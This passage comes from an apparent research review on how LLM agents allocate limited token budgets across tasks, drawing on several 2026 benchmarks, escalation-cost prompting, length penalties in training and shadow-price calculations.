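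The size of the gap is harder to trust. The oracle picks the budget levels that worked best in the recorded runs and is scored on those same runs, so luck inflates its score. For example, if a problem has a 40 percent chance of success at each of two levels, an oracle with enough budget for either will score the better of the two recorded rates, which averages about 52 percent. Any real allocation between those levels would average 40 percent.

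The comparison with an equal split has a similar flaw. Wang and colleagues report that, with the looser budget and no tools, an equal split beat the model's own division for three of the six models in one part of the paper and four in another. But this calculation counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt solved it within a sixth of the budget, while the model had only one attempt at each problem in the contest. A model that solves a problem 20 percent of the time has a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts.

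Better evidence comes from actual runs in which the researchers made the agent, under the tight budget, take one step that used the budget on every problem before taking a second on any. On programming, this raised the average number of problems solved from 2.60 to 4.10 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2.02 to 2.92 for GLM-5.2 and from 1.00 to 1.56 for Hy-3. The total budget was the same, so these agents had been dividing it badly.

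The order of the problems also mattered when it should not have. Without tools, all six models were less accurate on the last problem than on the first, at both budgets. With the tight budget, the first problem took between 20.5 and 52.9 percent of the output, where an equal share would be 16.7 percent. The problems differed in difficulty and the model could read all of them before starting, so it could have used difficulty rather than order to decide which to drop. If the problems had all looked alike, dropping the last would have been reasonable for an agent that did not have the budget for all of them.

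When an agent missed a problem that the oracle would have solved, the most common reason under the tight budget was usually that it had spent its actions on other problems. This accounted for 59 percent of such misses for Claude Opus 4.8, 66 percent for GPT-5.5 and 95 percent for Hy-3. Under the looser budget, four of the six models most often stopped after partial progress. A sunk-cost attachment to work already done could contribute to the first pattern, but it would make agents less likely to stop partway through a problem. Misjudging the value of the remaining actions could produce both patterns.

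Models often apply a rule in a written problem but not in their own work. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) studied reusable tools, which take part of a fixed budget to make and recover it only if the agent uses them again. Claude Haiku, Claude Opus, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol all chose almost optimally when the problem was an abstract text exercise. The first three failed to do so when they had to write the tools as scripts, even if nobody evaluated the scripts. GPT-5.6 Sol remained selective when the scripts were not evaluated and failed only when it had to construct them fully.

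Wang and Xu also trained a Qwen model on the abstract exercise. It learned to handle new wording but became no better at allocating effort to scripts. This suggests that good answers to written sunk-cost scenarios are weak evidence of how an agent uses its own budget.

Allocating resources seems no easier in longer tasks. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tested eleven models on managing a simulated company's resources, where a commitment limits what the company can do later. It found that current models still had difficulty allocating resources under uncertainty.

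### Stating the budget and naming the alternative

The agents in *R³-Bench* and *EcoAgent-Bench* had stated budgets, so a budget alone does not ensure that an agent uses it well. A budget limits how much an agent may use, but to decide whether to stop before that limit, the agent also needs to know the value of what would be left over.

Telling a model how much worse one outcome is than another can help, at least if the model reasons about it. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had models make a prediction and then either act on it or pass the case to a person. Passing a case on uses the person's time, but a wrong action is worse. If a wrong action is four times as bad as passing the case on, the model should act only when it is at least 75 percent likely to be right. The table gives the share of cases in which each model correctly chose whether to act or pass the case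 on.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much alone, but together they raised the share of correct choices by almost 17 points. The model had to know the price and also take the time to use it. (The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

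Fine-tuning Qwen on worked calculations raised its accuracy to almost 100 percent, including on a type of decision left out of the training. But DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had told the model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, which reduced the task to simple arithmetic. When they removed that figure, accuracy fell to about 84 percent because the model made one up. An agent dividing its tokens among tasks would have to estimate both its chance of success and how many tokens it would need.

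Naming the alternative is the remedy closest to Frederick and colleagues' reminder. The rule that made agents try every problem once goes further, since it forces them to gather evidence about each alternative. It helped all three models with programming, where compiling and testing quickly show whether an approach is working. But it lowered Hy-3's score on abstract reasoning from 1.22 to 0.48, and GLM-5.2's score on mathematics from 4.48 to 4.04. Trying each problem also uses part of the budget, so the rule helps only if the agent learns enough to allocate the rest better.

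### Charging for tokens in training

Developers can also train a model to use fewer tokens by subtracting a penalty from its reward for each one. The model then learns to stop when further thought would add less reward than the penalty removes, but the right penalty is hard to set.

*LACONIC* (2026) presents a method for training models to give shorter answers. With a target of 1,000 tokens, a low fixed penalty on length barely shortened the answers, while a high one shortened them so much that accuracy clearly fell. Adjusting the penalty during training to meet the target gave better accuracy with much shorter answers. In economic terms, this adjustment was a search for the shadow price of the token budget.

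That price is right for the problems and the budget used in training. Once training ends, the model's habits reflect it, but the workload can change. In the example with two tasks, the same tokens have very different shadow prices depending on what is waiting and how many are left:

| Token budget | Values of the waiting tasks | Shadow price per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 100 | 0.25 |
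| 60,000 | 100 and 60 | 0.86 |
| 60,000 | 100, 60 and 60 | 1.31 |
| 30,000 | 100 and 60 | 1.83 |
| 120,000 | 100 and 60 | 0.19 |

An agent trained with a fixed charge of 0.86 would divide 60,000 tokens perfectly between the two tasks. With 120,000 tokens, it would still stop after 60,000 and earn 125.4 units instead of a possible 152.3. With 30,000, it would plan to spend 35,000 on the larger task, run out before reaching the smaller one, and earn 77.7 units instead of 86.8.

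A newer training method, described in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), penalizes an agent for exceeding its token budget in proportion to the excess divided by twice the budget. Going 1,000 tokens over a budget of 10,000 lowers the reward by 0.05, while the same excess on a budget of 50,000 lowers it by 0.01. A larger penalty for a smaller budget makes sense because tokens are usually worth more when there are fewer of them. But a penalty based only on the budget cannot reflect how many other tasks are waiting or what they are worth. The first three rows of the table have the same budget, yet their shadow prices differ by a factor of five.

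A fixed charge can represent the opportunity cost in two situations. If an operator can buy unlimited tokens at a set price, it gives up money, and the charge should equal that price. If tokens are limited but the workload is large and steady, any one task barely changes the shadow price, so a constant is a good approximation. A fixed charge works poorly for an agent with a small budget and a changing list of tasks.

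For that agent, the software could recalculate the price as tasks arrive and finish, and put the current figure in the prompt. The model would need training at many prices so that it learned to follow the figure instead of a habit. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen on six cost ratios, it followed the stated ratio almost perfectly in single decisions, where the ratio stayed the same. Following a price that changes partway through a task may be harder. In *CostBench* (2025), which tests trip planning with priced tools, GPT-5 found the cheapest plan in just under 75 percent of the hardest tasks when prices were stable, and in about 35 percent when they changed along the way.
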